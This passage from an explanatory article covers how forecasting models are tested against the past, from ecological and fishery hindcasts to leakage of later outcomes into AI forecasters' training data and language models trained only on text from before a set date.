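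But in two of the three rows the improvement is only about 0.001. Averaging the two numbers removed the contradiction but added no knowledge about fire. A second adviser might give a 1% chance of a severe fire by 2040 and 2% by 2050 because it assumes that the valley will keep the climate of the last century. It could answer every other question on the same assumption and pass all the checks. If the real chances are 35% and 42%, its expected Brier scores exceed the best possible ones by 0.34² + 0.40², or about 0.28 over the two questions. For the adviser that contradicted itself, the excess is 0.12², or about 0.01, so its forecasts are far closer to the truth even though it failed a test that the second adviser passed. To learn before 2040 which adviser is closer, an evaluator needs records of real fires.

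## How do ecologists test long-range models against the past?

Foresters around the burnt slope have records of earlier fires and replantings. Ecologists use such records to test long-range models without waiting decades. In a hindcast, a model predicts a past period as if it had not yet happened, and researchers compare the predictions with what happened.

### Three tests that are easy to confuse

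Suppose an agency has records of replanted slopes from 1960 to 2020 and wants to test a model of how such forests grow. It has three options:

| Test | What the agency does | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Builds the model on all the records and checks how closely it reproduces them | The model can describe data it has already seen |
| Hindcast | Builds the model on the records up to 2000 and predicts 2001 to 2020 | The model can predict years it has not seen |
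| True forecast | Publishes predictions for 2030 and checks them in 2030 | The model can predict when nobody knows the answer |

Almost any model with enough adjustable numbers can fit the data well. The hindcast is a harder test, but the people who build the model usually know how 2001 to 2020 turned out, and that can influence their choices. Only the true forecast rules this out, and it can't be checked until the event happens.

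Studies use the word "hindcast" differently. *Forecasting biodiversity in breeding birds using best practices* (Harris, Taylor and White, 2018) uses it for any prediction of an event that has already happened. In *Ecosystem Model Skill Assessment. Yes We Can!* (Olsen, Fay and colleagues, 2016), it means how well a model fits the data its builders tuned it to. A reader told that a model has "good hindcast skill" therefore has to check which data its builders used.

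Test results also depend on which records the researchers hold back. *Effects of species traits and environmental predictors on performance and transferability* tested niche models, which predict where a species can live from the climate and other features of each place. The score was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random place where the species lives above a random place where it does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The models averaged 0.92 in cross-validation, which builds a model on some of the records and tests it on the rest, but 0.62 on records from a different period. Records held back at random usually come from the same years, and perhaps the same valley, as some of the records used to build the model, so predicting them correctly is weak evidence that the model can predict the future.

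### Hiding the latest years of a fishery

Fishery scientists have a routine for hindcasts. Catch limits depend on stock assessments, which estimate how many fish remain and how heavily people are fishing them, and nobody can observe either quantity directly. Kell, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of stock assessment methods*, therefore tested models of Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna on something observable, the catch rate, meaning how much tuna longline boats catch for a given amount of fishing. The method, which NOAA Fisheries, the US fisheries agency, calls hindcast cross-validation, goes like this:

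1. Remove the catch rates of the latest year and fit the model to the remaining data.
2. Predict the missing catch rates and compare them with the real ones.
3. Remove one more year and repeat, several times over.
4. Divide the model's average error by the average error of a naive forecast, which says that the catch rate will stay at its last known value.

The result is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

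MASE = average of |*y*_t − *ŷ*_t| / average of |*y*_t − *y*_(t−h)|

Here *y*_t is the real catch rate in year *t*, *ŷ*_t is the model's prediction of it from *h* years earlier, and *y*_(t−h) is the last value known at that time. An invented example with *h* = 1 starts from a catch rate of 100 in the year before the test:

| Year | Real value | Model's prediction | Model's error | Naive forecast | Naive error |
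|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 112 | 8 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 105 | 117 | 12 | 120 | 15 |
| 3 | 95 | 100 | 5 | 105 | 10 |
| 4 | 110 | 95 | 15 | 95 | 15 |
| Average | | | 10 | | 15 |

The MASE is 10/15, or 0.67, so the model's errors are a third smaller than those of the naive forecast. A score of 1 means the model is no more accurate than the naive forecast, and anything above 1 means the agency would do better by assuming no change. An accurate model can still score badly when the catch rate barely changes. If the catch rate moves by only 1 a year around 100, a model that is wrong by 2 gets a MASE of 2, although its predictions are within about 2% of the truth.

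Kell and colleagues compared the predictions of three models one and three years ahead. They chose three years because most tuna organisations reassess their stocks about that often. The most elaborate model, which was the base case for the official assessment, used all the available data, including the lengths of sampled fish. The best predictions came from a simpler version that kept the ages and regions of the fish but gave the length samples no weight. When the researchers cut the weight of the length samples in the elaborate model to almost nothing, its results became very similar to the simpler model's, so noise in the samples probably caused its worse predictions. The simplest model, which had neither ages nor regions, could not predict how catch rates diverged in the eastern part of the ocean.

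Hindcasts are good at finding this kind of fault. But the test was easier than a real forecast, because the models still received the total catches and fish lengths for the years whose catch rates were missing. Catch rates can also stay high while the number of fish falls, so a model could predict them well and still be wrong about the stock.

### What a passed hindcast is worth

Nobody knows which model of a real tuna population is right. Kapur, Ducharme-Barth and colleagues avoided this problem in *Good practices, trade-offs, and precautions for model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments* by simulating 96 fish populations and fitting models to the simulated data. Some models were correct, and others contained up to four deliberate errors, such as a wrong natural death rate. A MASE below 1 counted as a pass. Of the correct models, 66% passed, but so did 54% of the models with all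 four errors.

By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is correct rather than wrong in all four ways by 0.66/0.54, or about 1.2. An evaluator who starts with 50% confidence that the model is correct would move to 55% after a pass and to about 42% after a failure. The evaluator would learn slightly more from the fate of one forest, but that would take 40 years.

The errors were fairly mild. Kapur and colleagues sized most of them to change the estimate of the remaining stock by about 10%, and a hindcast might catch larger errors more often. Nearly all the models that failed several different tests were wrong, so it helps to combine a hindcast with other checks. The researchers advise against automatic pass/fail rules for most such tests.

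### An ecosystem off the US coast

Olsen and colleagues applied the same idea to a model of a whole ecosystem, covering 293,000 square kilometres of sea off the northeastern United States, from the Gulf of Maine to Cape Hatteras. The model simulates currents, nutrients, 18 fishing fleets and 45 groups ranging from dead organic matter to whales. Its builders tuned it to data from 1964 to 2004. They first made sure that no group died out, then adjusted the biology until the simulated biomass roughly matched trawl surveys and stock assessments, and then did the same for catches and fishing effort. They took particular care over seven kinds of fish, including cod, haddock and herring.

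The test compared the model's output for the following ten years, up to 2013, with new surveys and catch records that the builders had not used to tune it. They published the model in 2010, when some of the ten years had already passed, so the test falls between a hindcast and a true forecast. The test covered the biomass of each group, the landings (the catch brought ashore) and 22 ecosystem indicators, such as total biomass, the ratio of bottom-dwelling to open-water fish, and the value of the catch.

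Olsen and colleagues used seven measures of skill because each misses something. The average error can be zero when a model is 10 too high one year and 10 too low the next. Correlation shows whether two series rise and fall together, but not how close their values are. For the value of the catch, the average size of the error shrank in the forecast period, but the correlation became strongly negative because the simulated and real values moved in opposite directions. A manager using the model to predict whether the fishery would earn more or less would have got the wrong answer.

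Only one of the measures, modelling efficiency, has a natural pass mark:

modelling efficiency = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the observations and their average)

A perfect model scores 1, a model that predicts only as well as the average of the observations scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

The paper concludes that the model's skill in the forecast period was comparable to its skill in the period it was tuned to. Its summary figure makes this doubtful, because only 39% of the forecast scores were in the same range as the earlier scores or better. Taken literally, the paper's wording defines the "same" range as the 40th to 60th percentile of the earlier scores. By definition, 60% of the earlier scores are at or above the 40th percentile, so about 60% of the forecast scores should have been too if the forecasts were equally good.

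Counting how many series had a modelling efficiency above 0 gives a more favourable result:

| | Tuning period | Forecast period |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass (22 groups) | 5 | 6 |
| Landings (21 groups) | 4 | 9 |
| Ecosystem indicators (16 scored) | 1 | 7 |

So the model's performance did not collapse outside the data its builders had tuned it to, and this part of the claim seems fair. But its skill was low even in the tuning period, when it beat a plain average for only 10 of 59 series. In the forecast period it did so for 22. Olsen and colleagues call the low skill for most components discouraging and say that managers should not rely on this model alone.

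The model did best on the fish its builders had tuned it for most carefully. In the tuning period, its predictions were more accurate than the average biomass for 4 of those 7 fish and for 1 of the other 15 groups. In the forecast period, they were more accurate for 3 of the 7 and 3 of the 15. Careful tuning probably helped, but there was also less data for some of the groups the model predicted badly. Either way, good predictions for cod are little reason to trust the same model's predictions for squid.

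When a model's results don't match historical estimates, the estimates may be wrong. One model simulated more shrimp than the official stock assessments estimated, and later assessments also indicated higher numbers.

### Breeding birds and the long-run average

The bird study by Harris and colleagues used a much larger set of records, from the North American Breeding Bird Survey. Every year, volunteers and professionals in the survey count birds at fixed stops along 40-kilometre routes. The researchers built six models using the number of species seen on each route from 1982 to 2003, then predicted that number for each year from 2004 to 2013 on more than 1,200 routes.

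Two of the models were baselines. One predicted each route's long-run average number of species, and the other predicted the last number observed there. A third model based its predictions on trends and other patterns in each route's history. The remaining three predicted the number of species from climate, elevation and a satellite measure of how green the vegetation was. Two of these three modeled species individually, as many well-known projections of biodiversity loss under climate change do.

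All six models explained more than half of the variation in species numbers between routes. But none consistently beat the long-run average, and the three environmental models did worse than the models that used only a route's own history. The pattern-seeking model came closest, but in 67% of cases its formula had no trend and no carry-over from one year to the next, which made it practically the same as the average.

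These results are consistent because routes differ from each other far more than each one changes over time. In the training data, 70% of the variation came from differences between routes and 21% from differences between observers, which left 9% for everything else, including change from year to year. A model can score well just by predicting which landscapes have more birds, but forecasting how a landscape will change requires predicting the remaining 9%.

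Some of the models were also overconfident. One predicted each species separately and added up the results, and its 95% ranges contained only 72% of the real values. It calculated those ranges as if its errors for different species were independent, but a model that is wrong about one bird in a place is likely to be wrong about others there.

The study does not show that the long-run average will always forecast this well. Species numbers on these routes were nearly stable, varying by about 3.6 around an average of 51, which favors a forecast of no change. Even if many species left a route, others could replace them and keep the total steady. In a steadily drying valley, the average should become less accurate each decade. On the other hand, the hindcast gave the environmental models the actual climate data for 2004 to 2013, an advantage no real forecaster has. Harris and colleagues also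 archived forecasts up to 2050, which they plan to check as new surveys come in.

### Range maps that miss the changes

When the climate is changing, a better test is whether models can predict where species will appear and disappear. *Climatic Associations of British Species Distributions Show Good Transferability in Time* (Rapacciuolo, Roy and colleagues, 2012) used detailed maps of 1,823 species of British plants, butterflies and birds from two periods 20 to 40 years apart. The researchers built models from each species' distribution and the climate in the earlier period, then used the actual climate of the later period to predict which 10-kilometre squares each species would occupy.

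By the usual measure the models did fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.76. But 87% of squares had not changed status for the average species. Rapacciuolo and colleagues therefore scored the squares that had changed separately:

| Squares | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Status stayed the same | 75% |
| Status changed | 51% |
| Guessing at random | 50% |

A forecast of no change would have been right for 87% of squares. The averages above imply that the models were right for about 72% (0.87 × 75% + 0.13 × 51%). For species whose range had shrunk, the models did slightly worse than chance in the squares that changed (48%), which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to find species at risk.

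The models left out land use because no detailed maps of it existed for the earlier period, and habitat loss may explain many of the disappearances. The result is therefore evidence against predicting from climate alone, not against prediction in general. *Local colonisations and extinctions of European birds are poorly explained by changes* (Howard, Marjakangas and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness across Europe. *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models* reports that 50 experts, in discussions, identified the most pressing gap in research on such transfers as how to test whether a model will work in a new place or period.

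### Overfitting and picking the winner afterwards

A model overfits when it matches accidents in its data as well as lasting patterns. A model with ten adjustable numbers can often match ten measurements exactly and predict the eleventh badly. In *Identifying climate refugia for high‐elevation Alpine birds under current climate warming predictions*, for example, the algorithm with the best statistical scores produced ecologically unrealistic predictions. The researchers noticed this partly because some models did much worse on test data than on training data, and partly because they checked whether the relationships between birds and habitat made sense.

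A hindcast can expose overfitting only if researchers don't use the hidden years to build the model. If they repeatedly check the score and adjust the model, they gradually tune it to those years too. Trying many models at once has the same effect. Suppose a model with no skill has an even chance of beating the naive forecast in any one year. It then has a 1 in 32 chance of doing so five years running. Among 1,440 such models, about 45 would be expected to succeed, and their record would look excellent to anyone who didn't know about the rest.

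Kell, Mosqueira and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical validation of integrated stock assessment models to ensuring risk equivalence*, examined 1,440 versions of a model of Indian Ocean albacore tuna, one for each combination of options for seven uncertain assumptions. An analyst could conclude that the stock is being fished sustainably or overfished, depending on which versions they keep. Kell and colleagues recommend selecting and weighting the versions by prediction skill, using a procedure that everyone agrees on beforehand so that nobody can pick the versions that suit them. It would also help to set aside the data from one period until the choice is final, and then test the chosen versions against it once.

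These precautions depend on withholding the test years from the model. This is easy when the data are rows in a file, but a language model's training data may already describe what happened in those years, a problem known as leakage.

### Conditions without precedent

Even an honestly run hindcast tests a model only under conditions that have occurred. Kell and colleagues list constancy among the requirements for validating any model. This means that the system must keep working the same way over time, and the model must still hold when conditions it leaves out change.

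Two hypothetical models of oak on the slope above the town both predict that 80% of young oaks survive when the average summer temperature is between 15 and 20 °C. The first predicts the same survival rate in hotter summers, while the second predicts that survival falls by 20 percentage points for every degree above 20 °C. If all the recorded summers were between 15 and 20 °C, the models make identical predictions for them and get identical hindcast scores. For a summer of 23 °C, the first predicts 80% survival and the second 20%, and more data from the same range could not show which is right.

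In *Days of Future Passed*, Estrada-Peña (2026) built models of four tick species from the records of one or more decades between 1961 and 2025, then used them to predict later decades. Models built on only a few decades matched their own data best, but they often predicted later decades badly and did worse at this than models built on many decades. Estrada-Peña concludes that the share of suitable climates represented in the records matters more than the number of records.

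That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The study compared a model's map for a later decade with a map built from that decade's records to measure how much of the range of climates the model had captured. It compared the model's map with the same records to measure predictive success. Both measures depend on the same map and the same records, so they would tend to rise together whatever the cause. People also began looking for ticks far more intensively, and 37% to 67% of each species' records date from 2020 to 2025, so some apparent failures may reflect where people had started looking.

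To hindcast a 40-year plan in 2026, an agency needs slopes that foresters replanted by 1986, but those trees grew up in a cooler climate than new trees will face. Records from warmer regions can fill part of the gap, although the bird study suggests that a model can distinguish between places well and still predict change badly. The agency could also hold back the hottest and driest summers on record for testing, instead of the latest ones. A model that fails on those summers is unlikely to do better in the 2050s, while one that passes has at least predicted conditions somewhat outside the range of the data it was built on.

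## Can an AI adviser be tested on the past when it has read what happened?

The forestry agency could test its AI adviser with a hindcast. It would pick a slope that burned in 1986, describe it as foresters saw it then, ask what to plant, and compare the answer with what has grown there since. But the adviser's training data also include forestry journals, storm reports and local news from the 40 years after the fire. If the adviser recommends a species that did well, it may have worked this out from what foresters knew in 1986 or picked it up from what they wrote later, and the agency can't tell which from the recommendation alone.

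### How the outcome leaks into the test

The most obvious source of leakage is the training data. Evaluators can tell the adviser to use only what people knew in 1986, but it may be unable to. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) gave three language models this kind of instruction in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*. They split each model's explanation of a forecast into single claims, estimated how much each claim had influenced the forecast, and checked when it first became public. Claims from after the permitted date accounted for 1.0% to 5.2% of the estimated influence when the training data could contain the outcome, and 0.2% to 0.6% when it could not. The 1.0% to 5.2% range may be too low, because a model can use something it remembers without mentioning it.

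Testing a model only on events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, is safer but not entirely safe. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish the cutoff to tell users how current a model is and don't guarantee it. They tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it for the date the American and Chinese presidents had met that year, it reported no meeting, but when they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It might have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit in October, but Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months between any stated cutoff and the events used for testing.

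Search results can leak the outcome too. A search engine can restrict results to pages from before a chosen date, but people edit pages without changing the date, and the engine ranks old pages using current knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally known only with COVID-19. Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of leak on 827 questions that resolved after all three models' training cutoffs, so later information had to come from the search. Later information carried 16.7% to 18.5% of the weight. Checking the date of every claim and discarding the late ones cut this to between 2.7% and 4.2%.

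The choice of questions can also reveal the answers, which is easier to overlook. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a sensible question in 2021, and an evaluator could use it in 2025 because she had died. But a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can deduce the answer, since nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and others' test set, and at least 10% in Tao and others', could be answered this way. An agency would make the same mistake by asking whether a plantation will still be standing in 2050, because in 2026 it can only know the answer for plantations that have already died. Its files may also contain little about plantations that failed early, if nobody kept measuring them.

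### Searching an archive that no longer changes

A frozen archive can stop searches from revealing what happened later. In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built one from about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments written between January 2024 and January 2026. Each search returns only material written before the forecast date. The questions come from 216 markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, with almost equal numbers of "yes" and "no" outcomes. Nine models forecast each outcome, once from memory and once with access to the archive.

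Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B improved the most in relative terms, from 0.234 to 0.179. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. Only three models did better than that from memory, and six did with the archive.

Searching made the models' forecasts worse where Reddit offered mostly speculation. Many of the entertainment questions were about whether a certain song would reach number one that week, and most songs did not. When the models answered from memory, they usually leaned towards "no" and were right. When they searched the archive, they found posts from excited fans and moved away from that answer. An adviser that searched old trade magazines might be similarly misled by enthusiasm for a fashionable tree.

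The benchmark provides little evidence about long-range forecasting. Ye and colleagues set the date of each forecast to the day before the market closed. For markets that closed after the archive ended, they used the archive's last day, so the median gap between forecast and close was 23 days. They also used some hindsight to choose the questions, keeping only markets where an AI judge found strong evidence in the archive for the side that turned out to be right. Searching would probably help less on questions not selected this way. Freezing the archive also doesn't keep outcomes out of a model's training data. The nine models tested predate the test period, but newer ones may have learned the outcomes.

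### Why scores before and after the cutoff can mislead

Evaluators often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, they suspect it remembers them. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale.

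They did better because a model legitimately knows more about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later. Leakage produces the same pattern. The measured score *m* is

*m* = *m*₀ − *L*,

where *m*₀ is the score the model would get honestly and *L* is the improvement from leakage. Suppose an adviser scores 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it. Perhaps its honest score before the cutoff is 0.15 and nothing leaked, or perhaps its honest score is 0.25 and leakage improved it by 0.10. More questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but would not show how to divide it. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can never settle this. Even identical scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a test is clean.

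Evaluators therefore need information from outside the test, and knowing the model's exact training cutoff can be enough. The model's memory of outcomes stops abruptly at the cutoff, whereas its knowledge of the world should fade gradually. If the score jumps from 0.15 for questions that resolved just before the cutoff to 0.18 for those that resolved just after it, leakage accounts for about 0.03. This estimate applies only near the cutoff.

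A control model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes can be used to estimate leakage over the whole earlier period. Suppose the adviser's score worsens by 0.05 from the earlier questions to the later ones, and the control's worsens by 0.03. The estimated leakage is the difference, 0.02, so if the adviser scored 0.15 on the earlier questions, its corrected score is 0.17. The control may be less capable than the adviser, but its score must change between the two periods by as much as the adviser's would without leakage. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage with a better-matched control, but their estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the old GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control for a much newer model.

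They also found none in four other models whose raw scores looked suspicious, although their tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. But GPT-5.5's score jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, compared with forecasts that related models had made before the events. That estimate relies on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and a comparison with models from other companies gave 0.034, which could be chance.

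### What half a memory is worth

A model can benefit a great deal from leakage without remembering the outcome outright. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls the forecast part of the way towards what happened:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

Here *w* is the share of the leaked signal that the model uses, from 0 to 1. Subtracting the outcome from both sides gives

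error = (1 − *w*) × honest error.

The Brier score is the square of the error. If the honest score is *b*₀, the score with leakage is (1 − *w*)² × *b*₀, and the improvement is

*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)² × *b*₀ = *b*₀ · *w*(2 − *w*).

For an honest score of 0.20, this gives:

| Share of the leaked signal used | Brier score | Share of the full inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.162 | 19% |
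| 0.3 | 0.098 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Half the signal produces three quarters of the full inflation. Having read that oak came through later droughts well in similar valleys would be enough, even if the adviser had read nothing about the slope that burned in 1986.

Leakage matters most where the outcome was a surprise, because *b*₀ multiplies everything. Suppose an honest forecaster would have given each of two plantations a 90% chance of surviving, and one survived while the other died. Their honest scores are 0.01 and 0.81. Using half the leaked signal improves the first score by less than 0.01 and the second by about 0.61. A hindcast is therefore least trustworthy on failures nobody expected, which are the cases where an agency most needs good advice.

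Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by planting leaks in training data. They trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words), except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and had them removed for the other. One document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted most of these gains fairly well but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read.

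### Models with recent cutoffs

Neither correction works for a question that spans 40 years. If an evaluator asks the adviser to forecast, from 1986, an outcome that arrives a month after the adviser's training cutoff, the adviser cannot have read the outcome but has read about nearly everything that led to it. A clean control would have to be a model trained on no text from after 1986. Zhang and Stadie doubt that such models can stand in for a modern one, because they would be too outdated.

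Researchers have nevertheless built models with strictly dated training data, mostly for finance, where leaks of later information can make a trading strategy look profitable when it is not. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents one for every year from 1999 to 2024. To check for leaks, the researchers gave each model a list of three successive US presidents and asked for the next. The models answered correctly in 67 of 83 cases when the election fell within their cutoff and in none of 73 when it came later. The 67 correct answers matter because a model too weak to name any president would also have shown no leaks.

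In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, with data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, to measure how much a model's predictions improve when its training data covers the period being predicted. The models rated news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When each model rated headlines from the year after its cutoff, a one-standard-deviation increase in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.28 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated the headlines from all years, the figure was 0.33. The 2024 model may also be slightly better in general, but Yan and colleagues think differences in data quality are unlikely to explain the gap.

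Strictly dating a model's training text limits its ability. A judge preferred the answers of He and colleagues' models to those of an ordinary model of similar size only 13% to 17% of the time. The ordinary model had learned from about 31 times as much text. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, narrowed the gap with models of up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, and conclude that avoiding leakage reduces performance very little. Their results support this for everyday physical reasoning, where their largest model scored 78.9% and Google's Gemma 3 of the same size scored 80.0%, but not for easy school science questions, where the scores were 54.4% and 81.8%. Even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma is far weaker than any adviser an agency would choose in 2026.

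Even the oldest of these models, from 1999, allows a hindcast of only 27 years.

### Models that stop at 1930 or 1913

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen historical date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present one in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They knew of no larger vintage model when they released it in April 2026.

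To see how later history looks to talkie, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising it found each one:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

For a 100-byte description, a rise in surprise from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte means that the model assigns the text a probability about a million times lower. Surprise increased for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

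This suggests that the cutoff mostly works, but surprise is only a rough measure of foresight. A description of a moon landing can score as surprising because the model rates the event as unlikely or because the text contains names and words that were rare in its training data. The levelling off is also hard to interpret. Forecasts might stop getting worse after a few decades, or text about the 1960s might already be so unlike the training data that the scores can't rise much further for later decades.

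Luo, Shinnick and colleagues repeated the test in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and adding a modern model for comparison. Their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens written before the end of 1913. The vintage models' predictions of the event descriptions began to worsen for events shortly before their cutoffs and stayed worse for later ones, while the modern model's accuracy stayed roughly flat. The decline therefore can't be explained just by descriptions of recent events being harder for every model to predict.

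Both vintage models still contain leaks. Levine and colleagues report that talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from modern introductions to old books and from wrongly dated files. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records, which may date a volume of a journal or other series by the year the series began. Later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 therefore passed the filter.

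Luo and colleagues also asked the models about individual events. The instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to answer questions, did as follows when a correct answer had to include the year:

| | Correct on events before the cutoff | Correct on events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, version with the most training examples | 6.2% | 0.1% |

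The low numbers on the right are less reassuring for TypewriterLM than for talkie, because a model that can recall only 6.2% of the events it was supposed to learn about would also fail to recall most leaked events. If leaked events were as easy to recall as the others, a score of 0.1% would mean that about 1.6% of later events had leaked (0.1/6.2).

The loss of ability is larger than for the models with recent cutoffs. On easy school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 43.3%, talkie 55.8%, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, 77.4%. The age of the text explains only part of the older-text models' lower scores. Levine and colleagues trained a second version of talkie on modern web text with the same amount of computation. It scored higher on tests of knowledge, but the gap roughly halved when they removed questions that would make no sense to someone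 in 1930. Scanning errors are another likely cause. In their experiments, models trained on text from conventional scanning software performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

Training a vintage model to give advice can expose it to modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during training, and acknowledge that this inevitably shapes its behaviour. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made of words from the old texts, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". This method is stricter, but it leaves their model worse at following instructions than talkie.

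### What a 40-year hindcast of advice would need

A hindcast from 1986 to 2026 would need a model whose training text ends in 1986, and there may not be one yet. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, surveys earlier models trained on text up to a set date. Those that generate text have cutoffs of 1946 or earlier, or of 1999 or later. Newer models, such as the classical Chinese one in *Lüshi-1840* (2026), mostly cover other languages and earlier periods. Copyright is one likely reason for the gap. Levine and colleagues chose a 1930 cutoff because works published up to then are in the public domain in the United States.

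An agency could instead run the test on an earlier period. It could ask talkie about slopes that foresters replanted in 1931 and check how they looked in 1971, or use one of the Ranke-4B models, whose cutoffs run from 1913 to 1946, for a hindcast that ends in the 1980s. The model would need the information a forester had at the time, such as the soil survey and rainfall records of 1930, without later revisions. Whoever writes the questions in 2026 must also avoid hinting at the outcome. If drought killed the trees, for example, asking specifically about drought would give away part of the answer.

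The agency should choose the slopes before it looks at how they turned out. For example, it could take every slope in the 1931 planting register, including those that later drop out of the records. It also needs many slopes, spread across different regions.

Advice is harder to score than a forecast, because foresters may not have planted the species talkie recommends. The agency could score talkie's estimate of the probability that the species they did plant would survive, but this would test its forecasting rather than its advice. Old planting trials would be more useful, because foresters planted several species side by side and recorded how each grew. The agency could then compare the species talkie recommends with the others on the same site.

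Small leaks would not necessarily ruin such a test. Suppose 1% of the outcomes leaked completely, and all were surprises on which the adviser would otherwise have had a Brier score of 0.81. The leak would improve its average score by 0.01 × 0.81, or about 0.008. The adviser in the earlier example, which could tell promising slopes from poor ones, beat the regional average by 0.04, five times as much. But this calculation covers only outcomes that leak outright. If a few modern forestry manuals with old dates had slipped into the training data, they could slightly improve every answer, and questions about famous events would not reveal it.

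### Does a vintage model's record say anything about a current adviser?

If talkie predicted the forests of 1971 better than a naive baseline, this would show that the texts of 1930 contained enough information to predict something about them. In finance, He and colleagues interpret their results in this way, as a lower bound on what is predictable. A dated model in their trading test achieved 54% of the risk-adjusted return of a larger ordinary model, so they conclude that at least this share of the return does not depend on leakage. If talkie did badly, the agency could not tell whether the forests were unpredictable or talkie was too weak.

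The agency would learn little from either result about the quality of its current adviser. The two systems have different information, and a model's recall of similar cases seems to affect its forecasts. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) tested four frontier models on prediction markets that were still open. Forecasts were closer to the market price where the model recalled similar past events more accurately. In a further analysis, forecasts were worst where the model had recalled the wrong outcome for such events. The study used market prices because the outcomes were not yet known, and it can't show that better recall causes better forecasts. Still, a current adviser could fail because it recalls a 1990s drought incorrectly, an error that no model from 1930 could share.

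A series of vintage models of different sizes would be more informative than one model's record. If skill at forecasting 40 years ahead rose steadily with size, we would have some reason to expect more of a current adviser. Levine and colleagues hope to measure how forecasting improves with model size and worsens as the forecasts reach further ahead. But the trend might not carry over to ordinary models. In a stock-trading test, *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) found that larger models with dated training data did better, while larger ordinary models did worse in the test period meant to be free of memorized outcomes. The suggested explanation is that larger ordinary models have stronger false expectations based on the past they have memorized. This is only one result from finance, but it is a reason to avoid extrapolating from talkie to a frontier model.

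A developer, unlike an agency, could use its current methods to train two small models that differ only in their training cutoff, and give both the same 40-year hindcast. Though small, the models would at least share the training methods of the adviser that the agency uses. The difference between their scores would combine leakage with any benefit from the later model's additional text, so the developer would need to make the models equally capable in other ways. Zhang and Stadie name a pair of equally capable models with different cutoffs as a next step for measuring leakage.

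Vintage models may also help test the evaluator's methods. An agency could collect several hundred of talkie's forecasts for 1971, find the ones that contradict each other, and check whether they were less accurate than the rest. Modern evaluators could look for contradictions without leaking knowledge of later events into the test. It would be harder to test people or AI systems that review talkie's reasoning, because they already know which droughts and tree diseases came after 1930.

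## Which early signs can stand in for the distant outcome?

A hindcast relies on forests that have already grown. Once the agency has replanted the slope, it can also watch the new trees, for example by counting the surviving seedlings in year 5. Seedling survival would be a proxy, an early measurement that people use in place of an outcome they can measure only much later. Using it would cut the wait for evidence from 40 years to five, but if it doesn't predict the later outcome, it could make the agency confident in the wrong plan.

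### What ecologists watch

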